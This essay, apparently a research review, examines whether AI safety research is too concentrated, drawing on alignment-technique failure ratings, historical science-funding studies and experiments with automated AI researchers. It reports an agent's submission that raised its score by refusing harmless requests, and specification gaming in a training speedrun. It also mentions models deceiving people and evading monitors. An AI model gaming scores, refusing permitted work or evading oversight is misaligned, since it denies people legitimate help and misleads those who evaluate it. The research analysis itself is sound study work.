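| Iterated amplification | prone | – | – | – | – | – | prone |

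Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fit most easily into current training, but they offer limited extra protection when combined. They share five of the seven conditions, so any of those five could defeat all three. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same ratings on all seven. A company that added one to the other might get a better-behaved model day to day, but by these ratings it would not be protected against any new kind of failure.

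Scientist AI has the fewest definite weaknesses (one), followed by representation engineering and iterated amplification (two each). Scientist AI and representation engineering have no definite weakness in common. Dung and Mai are also interested in combining representation engineering with debate. Debate might catch a deceptive model that had learned to fool representation engineering, and representation engineering might cope with collusion between the debaters. These two techniques share only the risk of bad generalisation.

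It is less clear that a company could use these combinations. Scientist AI would probably need different training from today's models, and would be much less capable for some time. Its one definite weakness is that companies won't pay for it, and if they don't, it can't protect against the other six conditions. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that publicly funded projects develop it. Debate would be easier to fit into existing methods, but nobody has shown that it works in training a leading general-purpose model.

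### How much the ratings can bear

The ratings are Dung and Mai's reasoned judgements, not experimental measurements, and others could reasonably rate several differently. For example, Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table doesn't count either as a weakness. Adding both would give it four weaknesses and make it look much less distinctive.

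Counting the conditions also treats them as equally likely and equally serious. A technique with one very likely weakness may be worse than a technique with four unlikely ones. Some categories are also broader than others. "Generalisation" covers almost any way that good behaviour in training could fail to carry over, so it isn't surprising that six techniques are prone to it. Two of them might generalise badly in different models, or at different times in the same model, and then one could work where the other fails.

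Dung and Mai call something a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, which could mean 5% or 100%. The chance that every technique fails at once depends heavily on that figure. Suppose a shared condition has a 20% chance of arising. If it does, each of ten techniques independently has a 50% chance of failing, and otherwise none fails. Each technique still fails 10% of the time, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 5,000. This is roughly two million times higher than if the failures were independent, and about 500 times lower than if the techniques always failed together. The table can't show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

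It also covers only methods for aligning a model. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, testing and other measures meant to limit the harm from a misaligned model. A real company would use some of these, and they may have different weaknesses. For example, a monitor can block a dangerous command even if the model's training generalised badly, but only if the model hasn't learned how to get around monitors.

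### Crowded topics and shared weaknesses

The ordinary concentration index would miss the problem in this table. If equal numbers of people worked on the seven techniques, the effective number would be 7, the highest possible. One way to include shared weaknesses is to count how similar the techniques are:

D = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼsᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of people working on technique i, and sᵢⱼ is the number of conditions that both i and j are prone to, divided by the number that at least one of them is prone to. Human feedback and AI feedback share five conditions out of six, so their similarity is 0.83. Debate and representation engineering share one out of six, which gives 0.17. Each technique has a similarity of 1 with itself. If no two techniques shared a condition, D would equal the ordinary index.

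If the seven techniques are equally staffed and "unclear" counts as not prone, D is about 2.2. By these ratings, the seven offer about as much variety as two techniques with nothing in common. The exact figure is not very reliable because it rests on the same judgements as the table, but it shows that a field can spread its people evenly and still have methods that fail together.

A crowded agenda can still contain varied work. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, is one of the most crowded agendas in the *Shallow Review*, with more than 100 staff and 57 listed outputs. If they all try the same tricks, most of them are wasting their time, but if each tries a different kind of attack, the work needs many people. A headcount can't distinguish these cases.

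The largest agenda, iterative alignment, gives more reason for concern. The *Shallow Review* says it depends on many assumptions, including that AI will improve smoothly, that dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment, and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Not everyone who does this work believes all of these, and many companies would do it anyway to make their products more useful. Still, if models turn out to deceive people early and well, hundreds of people's work could become unreliable at once, including some listed under separate headings because it uses different techniques.

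Researchers could measure some of this overlap directly by trying several methods on the same 100 deliberately flawed models and recording which flaws each method missed. If two methods each missed 20 flaws independently, about four of those flaws would be the same. If 15 were the same, using the second method after the first would catch only five more. The standard set of test models that Marks proposes for alignment auditing could provide this comparison if researchers reported which flaws each tool missed as well as its total score. Marks's warning about planted flaws would also apply, since two methods might look independent on planted flaws and still miss the same natural one.

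## Studies of directed and undirected research in other sciences

Counts of people and money describe how AI safety research is organised, but they can't be used to tell whether another arrangement would lead to more discoveries. People on both sides look to the history of older sciences for evidence of that. Ngo cited Newton and Darwin in defence of curiosity-driven research, and someone who favours research with set targets could just as easily cite the Apollo programme. Either side can pick a famous case, so studies that count many cases, or compare similar scientists under different conditions, are better evidence.

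### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s the US Defense Department studied what its research spending had done for its weapons. Teams of its own scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo plane and a night-vision scope, for ideas that earlier equipment of the same kind hadn't used. Starting with the engineers, the teams traced each idea back to the person who had thought of it by asking each source where it came from. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covers 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work of testing it.

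*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) had already summarised the results in *Science*. It attributed nearly 95% of the 710 events to a recognised defence need and only 0.3%, or about two events, to undirected science, meaning research that aims to extend knowledge and isn't part of a larger programme with a practical purpose.

This was unwelcome news for the National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected science. It commissioned a rival study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers the histories of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules so that chemists can study them) and magnetic ferrites, the materials in early computer memories. The ferrite history begins with crystal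 chemistry in 1895 and passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism before it reaches a commercial computer in the early 1950s. About 70% of the key events in the five histories were "nonmission" research, done to gain knowledge without special regard for its use. About 20% were mission-oriented research, and 10% were development.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
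| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 mostly civilian innovations |
| Period | After 1945 | Back to the 1850s |
| What the researchers traced | Improvements on earlier equipment | Key events leading to the first version |
| Share from undirected or nonmission research | 0.3% | About 70% |

Each study's findings suited its sponsor, and the studies' designs explain much of the difference between them. Hindsight's teams counted only the advances that separated a new system from an older one. Missiles from 1945 and 1960 both depend on Newton's laws, so a comparison between them leaves out Newton's contribution. Sherwin and Isenson recognized this, and wrote that their results didn't call into question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They also wrote that this science seemed to reach engineers mainly through textbooks,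 handbooks and university courses.

The TRACES figures give a rough idea of how much the length of the look-back matters. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, researchers had already done 70% of the nonmission work behind it but only 38% of the mission-oriented work. If all the development came later, someone who looked back only twenty years would put the nonmission share of the work at about 48%, instead of the 70% in TRACES. With a ten-year look-back, it would be about 37%. Both shares are much lower than 70% but still far above 0.3%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

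The studies' results depend partly on their choice of cases. The Defense Department mostly studied better versions of things that already existed, such as howitzers and torpedoes, while TRACES studied new things and stopped at the first version, before engineers had begun the long work of improving it. The results also depend on how undirected research is defined. A physicist who studies solids at a telephone company may simply be curious, while the company hopes for a better amplifier. Whether this work counts as undirected depends on whose motive is recorded.

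In a 2019 comparison of the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Zach Pirtle and Jared Moore defend Hindsight's shorter period. They point out that for each system, the number of events fell as the teams looked further back, starting well before the twenty-year limit. This is some evidence that the limit didn't exclude many events. But it doesn't rule out an earlier burst of basic research, and in TRACES, nonmission work peaked between twenty and thirty years before an innovation.

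Both counts also give every event equal weight. The transistor was one of the few cases in Hindsight where recent science gave engineers a fundamentally new way of doing something, and a great many later weapons used it. Counting it as one of 710 events gives very little idea of what those weapons would have been like without it.

Both studies also started from successes and looked backward, so neither shows how often directed or undirected research succeeds. This limitation matters more for planning research. If a thousand curious physicists produced one transistor and a thousand directed engineers produced fifty improved gyroscopes, Hindsight's method would record the fifty-one events but not the people who found nothing.

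### Firm goals and free methods

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also described how some of the most productive programmes worked, which may be more useful than the famous percentages. These programmes had specific goals but left researchers free to try several ways of reaching them. For example, the Air Force's Navaho missile needed guidance and engines that nobody could yet build. Researchers pursued several kinds of guidance at once, including systems that measured the missile's motion and systems that took bearings from stars. The Air Force eventually cancelled Navaho, but other weapons made wide use of what the researchers had learned.

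This approach involves working backward to choose the problem and exploring to choose the method, much as Perez's team did with adversarial robustness. It also avoids some of the risk of a narrow target problem, because researchers who share a goal can make different assumptions about how to reach it, though they can still all be wrong about the goal.

A smaller finding bears on correlated agendas. The investigators examined some important scientific contributions that hadn't come from the recognised experts of the time. In these cases the researcher and their peers knew about each other's work but disagreed sharply about whether the approach had any merit. The researcher left the group and found funding elsewhere, and the approach later proved useful. The investigators concluded that every scientific field needs several sources of funding. Here too they saw only the dissenters who turned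 out to be right. Their cases show that a single funder can miss a useful approach, but not how many bad ideas a second funder would have to support to save one good one.

### Following patents back to grants

Patents list the scientific papers they draw on, which let Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) study a much larger set of cases. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* linked patents to more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2007. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent. About 30% produced a paper that a patent later cited, so the research was mostly put to use through other people's work.

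Basic and applied grants showed no systematic difference in how often patents drew on them. This is the best evidence in this section that research can be useful without anyone planning the use. It is also a little awkward for advocates of either directed or undirected research, since neither approach made a grant more likely to contribute to an application.

The comparison is narrower than the one between Hindsight and TRACES. The NIH exists to improve health, and its reviewers have to approve even the basic grants, so researchers with those grants aren't free to study whatever they like. A citation in a patent is also weak evidence that the invention depended on the paper, because inventors may cite a paper as background. Counting these citations also gives a patent on a drug that saves a million lives the same weight as a patent nobody uses.

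### Paying for people or for projects

Another claim is that funders discourage long shots by demanding quick, predictable results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this by comparing two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses researchers rather than projects. It supported them for five years at a time, usually renewed their funding at least once, was lenient at the first review, and let them change direction. A standard NIH grant was shorter and paid for a particular project, and renewal depended more on how that project had gone.

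The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but didn't have HHMI's support. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier careers most resembled the HHMI group's.

HHMI's investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than their peers, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. They also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before their appointment. Their topics changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new areas. If HHMI had simply picked people who were about to do well anyway, one would expect more hits but not more flops, so the flops are evidence that these scientists took more risks.

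Flops rose by about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped seems to have stayed roughly the same, while the share that became major hits rose by about 40% (1.96/1.39). That result is favorable enough to be suspicious, and the blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". HHMI also gave its investigators money and prestige, and its judges may have noticed promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. The study can't separate these factors from the length of the grant or the tolerance of failure.

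In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham (2023) isolated the effects of a grant's terms by offering academics hypothetical grants of randomly chosen size and length and asking how each would change their research. Longer grants made academics more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, and the effects of grant design were generally small. Myers and Tham suspect that a grant's terms matter more for who applies than for how recipients behave. Academics may not predict their own behaviour well, but the findings are a reason not to expect other funders to match HHMI's results just by lengthening their grants.

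### How reviewers treat novel proposals

High-risk projects also need reviewers' approval. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl describe an experiment on this at a leading medical school. They randomly assigned 150 short research proposals to 142 expert reviewers, 15 proposals each. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals. The experimenters measured a proposal's novelty by whether it combined medical subject terms that earlier papers had never combined.

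Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of what might go wrong. The second result is evidence against the idea that experts promote their own topics. However, Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), which studied real grant panels, found that NIH reviewers favored projects in their own area but were also better at judging them.

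Random assignment rules out the possibility that the novel proposals happened to go to the strictest reviewers. But nobody can randomly assign novelty to an idea, and most unusual combinations of ideas are unusual for a good reason, so some of the highly novel proposals may have deserved their low scores. To show that reviewers were wrong, the experimenters would have had to fund the rejected proposals and wait for the results.

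*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt, 2025) covers more than 100,000 NIH grants that came up for renewal between 1980 and 2015. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured risk in four ways, including whether scientists had moved away from their previous work and whether they stood out from others in their field. On every measure, riskier grants were markedly less likely to be renewed, and the penalty was larger for new investigators and in newer areas of research. Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for many characteristics of the scientists and their institutions, but because the study was observational, an unmeasured difference in quality could still explain part of the gap.

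This and the experiment make it likely that ordinary peer review puts long shots at a disadvantage, but they don't show how large a disadvantage would be justified.

### When a star dies

Shimi worries that leading researchers can narrow a field without meaning to. Researchers can't test this by removing leaders at random, but early deaths approximate that experiment, because a scientist's death usually has nothing to do with the prospects of the subfield. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing their subfields with similar ones whose stars survived.

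After a star scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, which made up for the decline within about five years. Many were outsiders to the subfield. Their papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Few of the stars had been in a position to block rivals directly, as journal editors or members of grant panels. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice. They were slower to enter a subfield after its star died if the remaining researchers were a close-knit group, or if the star's collaborators controlled access to funding and journals. So leaders can narrow a subfield even if they treat everyone fairly, and their influence may continue through their collaborators after they die.

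Eight percent is a modest change, and it doesn't mean that a subfield is better off without its leader, who may have created it, trained many of its members, or saved them from years of bad ideas. Outsiders don't generally do better work either. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. The penalty also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed people into new areas. Both findings can be true, since the average newcomer may struggle while the few who find an opening after a star's death do well.

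Accurate information can narrow a search even when nobody is directing it. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann et al., 2024) reports an online experiment in which people searched among projects whose values they didn't know. When the experimenters revealed the true value of one project that was attractive but not the best, people earned up to 17% less than those who started with no information, and were up to 54% less likely to discover the best project. This resembles the worry about narrow target problems, where a field can see steady progress on one problem and none on the others. But the participants were choosing among a few artificial projects with fixed values, whereas progress on a research problem can reveal which problem to try next.

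### How much of this applies to AI safety

Most of the modern studies use citations or something like them to decide what succeeded. Biologists often cite papers because they are right and useful, but also because they are fashionable. In 2024, a study of interpretability that counted citations would probably have rated the main papers on sparse autoencoders as successes, and concluded that funding a researcher who ignored the method was a poor investment. Google DeepMind's team changed its mind about the method the following year. If a whole field makes the same mistake, its members will cite one another's mistaken papers, so citations will measure how far the mistake has spread.

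In medicine, an independent test may eventually correct popular but mistaken ideas, because a drug has to work in patients. Alignment has no equivalent test that researchers can safely run. So even a perfect replication of the HHMI study, with alignment researchers instead of biologists, might show only that long grants produce more popular alignment research.

AI safety research may also have less time to become useful. In Project Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, and some undirected research took twenty or more. If dangerous AI is less than ten years away, then with similar delays most undirected research would be useless and much directed research would be late. However, software develops faster than missiles. An influential paper on sparse autoencoders appeared in 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic used them to help examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its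 release. But this is one quick success with a tool for existing models, so it is a poor guide to how long a new theory of agency would take.

The youth of the field could favour either side. The engineers studied in Hindsight could work on specific goals partly because earlier scientists had discovered the laws of motion and electromagnetism. Garrabrant and Demski think that alignment researchers lack the corresponding concepts. If they are right, Hindsight's 0.3% describes a stage that alignment hasn't reached, and TRACES, which starts much earlier in the life of a technology, is the better comparison. People who think that machine learning and statistics already supply enough theory will prefer Hindsight. Which study is the better comparison therefore depends on the same disagreement about alignment that the historical evidence was supposed to help settle.

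The studies also involved unusual people. HHMI chose scientists with excellent records, and Nintil doubts that its approach would work as well beyond a narrow elite. In Myers and Tham's survey, only professors with secure jobs said that longer grants would make them take more risks. Many AI safety researchers are early in their careers and depend on their next grant. A funder that wants them to take more risks may have to promise support after a failure as well as longer grants. Perez's advice that newcomers shouldn't work purely bottom-up without a mentor also fits this evidence better than telling everyone to explore.

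The results about reviewers probably transfer best, because AI safety funders also rely on experts to read proposals. Funders could check this themselves by adopting Krakovna's suggestion of a lottery among proposals that pass a quality screen. The funded and unfunded applicants would then differ only by chance, and funders could follow both groups for several years to learn what the money changed. To learn whether it made AI safer, they would still need judges who can recognise good alignment research, preferably including some who don't share the applicants' assumptions.

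## Experiments on whether AI researchers widen or narrow the search

AI systems now propose methods, run experiments and write up the results, so researchers can start the same system many times, change one instruction and count the distinct ideas. They can't do this with human scientists, because nobody can rerun a career with a different mentor or a longer grant to see whether the ideas improve. The counts also matter because the more safety research AI systems do, the more their habits will determine what the field tries.

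### Working backward from a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, wrote a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and received a score. It could also see what the other four had tried.

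The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean, which is low if the score on any one benchmark is low. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. This scoring suits backward reasoning very well, because an agent can see which benchmark is holding the score down, ask what would raise it, try that, and soon learn whether it worked. People had already done the harder part of the backward reasoning, which was deciding that these failures mattered and finding benchmarks to stand in for them.

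For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of work in technical AI safety. Each researcher spent up to eight hours on an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the people closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. It shows what repeated attempts with scores can achieve on a measurable problem, but it doesn't show that an agent's first idea is better than a person's.

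A high score can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 71% of that gap. The same method closed only 2% on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−12%). In a week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission got more than twice the score of the eventual winner, partly by refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this, and one of their rules excluded the submission.

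### Choosing what is worth trying

AI systems also do well at choosing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended machine-learning problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the models' programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

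*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge which research projects deserve the effort. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept only ratings that a researcher felt strongly confident about, and used pairs of proposals rated at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would choose the higher-rated proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose it 60% of the time.

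Coin flips would match or beat Fable's score about 4% of the time. Because Fable was the best of many models, the chance that at least one of them would score this well by luck is higher than that. Nearly all the others scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web, so both may have performed below their best. The test also measures agreement rather than correctness, and before any discussion the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. High-variance proposals probably divide reviewers most, and filtering for confident, widely separated ratings tends to remove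 them. A model could therefore do very well on this test without being able to identify which high-variance proposals are worth backing.

A larger test would reduce the role of luck. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from papers submitted to a conference, each labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. But a model that learned to match reviewers might also learn the dislike of novelty seen in the medical-school experiment.

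Together, these results give a research manager good reason to assign AI systems problems with a scoring metric. If many managers do this, automated research will favour narrow target problems even if nobody thinks they are the most important.

### How alike the ideas are

Agents also tend to choose similar methods for the same problem. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In both cases the agents followed the dominant literature. On two other failures, however, they changed technique partway through when another one worked better.

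Chen and colleagues measured variety by sorting the methods into families and calculating the entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the shares of recent methods in each family. Entropy is 0 bits if every method comes from one family, and 3 bits if eight families are equally common.

They tried to increase variety by giving five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. These teams began with 1.9 bits of variety, compared with 1.5 for teams whose agents all started from one human idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, both kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common families. The teams with five starting ideas also scored no better.

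Wen, Qiu and colleagues got a different result in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their AI agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Each method was scored by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovered. Nine agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own labels. Another nine, each given a different, loosely described direction, stayed varied, improved much faster and reached 0.97. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods.

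The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the five human ideas stopped making a difference too early to show what lasting variety would do. The variety did last in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A loose direction may leave an agent room to adapt when its first attempt fails, while a specific idea is easier to abandon. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of the ideas were alike, and the agents did much worse with them. But the main comparison was between one team of nine and another, so luck could account for some of the difference.

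Agents in both experiments could read each other's results, so some of the convergence may have been copying. Preventing copying might worsen results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from a sycophancy run, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, though this was a single run. Zollman's doctors faced a similar tradeoff between learning quickly from colleagues and continuing to test more treatments.

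A language model also repeats itself. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 per topic, or 5%, were left. Yet expert reviewers rated the model's best ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. A reviewer who sees only a few ideas can find each one novel even when the model has written many near-duplicates of it.

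Training a model to produce better ideas can narrow its search. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs a model's ideas as experiments and feeds back the results. With evolutionary search, which keeps the best ideas and varies them, the system found a way of training language models that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method. With reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce higher-scoring ideas, the average idea improved but the best one didn't, because the model converged on simple ideas. This is the wrong trade for long-shot research, where one excellent idea is worth more than a slightly better average.

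Asking for novelty helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues ran agents whose methods had to be surprising enough to pass another model's test. On a 100-point novelty scale, the winning method's score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but results were mixed in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. There, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, while the novel method for sycophancy was worse. Two cases are too few to establish how often novelty helps, but they show that the agents' usual choice wasn't always the best.

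### Whether mixing models helps

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that major discoveries are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI systems than from one very capable system. A diverse group considers more hypotheses and is less likely to settle too early on one that looks promising. Some of its members can also follow the evidence cautiously while others speculate. As an example of settling too early, they cite research on stomach ulcers. An influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to excess acid, but a few kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis, which was correct.

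Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI systems differ. Developers can increase the randomness in a model's output, tell copies of it to reason from different perspectives, or use models with different designs and training data. The third method produces the deepest differences. If a model lacks information about a chemical interaction, for example, telling it to play devil's advocate won't supply that information. Singer and Garzino Demo also think AI systems can have the benefits of diversity without the problems that arise among people, such as friction between colleagues who use different methods.

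Part of their case comes from two models of scientific communities, one by Weisberg and Muldoon and the other by Zollman. The corrected version of Weisberg and Muldoon's model no longer shows an advantage for mavericks, and Zollman's supports less communication only when the problem is hard. The practical argument doesn't depend on either model, but it requires that different AI systems make different mistakes.

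Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

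*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar result on a research task, training an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their improvement by shortening the training schedule, and every run of both models cut it from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable, a newer and better model, found ideas that neither of the others had, so other improvements were available, though the shorter schedule may have been the obvious one to try. In this experiment, adding a better model increased the variety of ideas more than adding a second company's model did.

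Researchers who use varied methods may still share a blind spot about the problem. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. The test rewards models for predicting what people will do, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would count against them. Still, if AI systems choose the same broad directions as the people who supervise them, they are unlikely to notice when those directions are wrong.

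In alignment research, shared mistakes are worse than wasted effort. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI research agents share weights, training methods and data, so a thousand studies by these agents could be much weaker evidence than they seem.

### Cheap labour and long shots

One argument that AI researchers will widen the search is that they cost less than people. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the language model and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Wen and colleagues' agents cost $22 an hour, including the computing power for experiments. At these prices, a field can afford projects that nobody would risk a career on. A junior researcher who spends two years on a failed idea may never get another grant, but an agent that spends two days on one costs about $1,000. Carlsmith expects automated researchers to be able to do a huge amount of empirical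 testing, and Wen and colleagues hope this will free people for vaguer and riskier work.

There is some evidence that AI agents will try things people wouldn't. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which the researchers thought people might not have come up with, selected training examples whose labels were consistent with how the strong model grouped similar texts. It recovered 75% of the performance gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that with enough attempts, a field may need diversity more than good taste. However, the agents were trying unlikely approaches to a problem that people had chosen, and the methods transferred unevenly. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a production-scale model, the half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

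The extra attempts help only to the extent that they differ from one another. In the earlier example, the twenty long shots were really four ideas, each tried by five teams. With lower prices, teams can fund many more attempts at the same four ideas without trying a new one.

People also have to work out what the agents found. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read through them often formed wrong or biased impressions. Someone with time to study only three runs out of a hundred may well choose the three that look most familiar, which would narrow the search even if the agents had widened it.

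The broadest evidence is about scientists who use AI as a tool. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. AI users seem to work on topics where data is plentiful, which is another case of the streetlight effect. The comparison is observational, so ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner. Most of the papers also predate AI agents, which might be cheap enough to use in areas with little data.

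### A test that could decide

To settle the question, researchers could take 50 hard problems that people have solved but not yet published, and give each to 20 copies of one model, to 20 agents with different assigned directions, to a mixture of models from different companies, and to 20 people. If an average agent solves a share p of the problems and the group together solves a share S, the group is worth about this many independent agents:

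n = ln(1 − S) / ln(1 − p)

If each agent solves 5% of the problems, 20 independent agents would together solve 64%. If the 20 agents together solve only 23%, they do about as well as five independent agents would. Because some problems are harder than others, even independent agents tend to fail on the same ones, so this equivalent number of agents is useful mainly for comparing groups on the same problems. At eight hours per problem, 20 people would cost $1.2 million at Chen and colleagues' rate, and 20 agents would cost about $176,000 at Wen and colleagues' rate, so the human group might have to attempt fewer problems.

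The most important result would be how the share of problems solved changes as the number of agents rises from 20 to 200. If it levels off below the share that the people solve collectively, AI systems narrow the search, and lower prices won't fix that. If it keeps rising and passes the human share, the case for cheap long shots is right, at least for problems whose answers can be checked.

Testing how AI researchers affect the choice of problems would take a slower experiment. Funders could give a random half of their applicants a large budget for AI agents and the other half the same amount to spend on people. Two years later, judges who didn't know which group had the AI budget could sort the projects by the assumptions they relied on and count how many assumptions only one group had explored.
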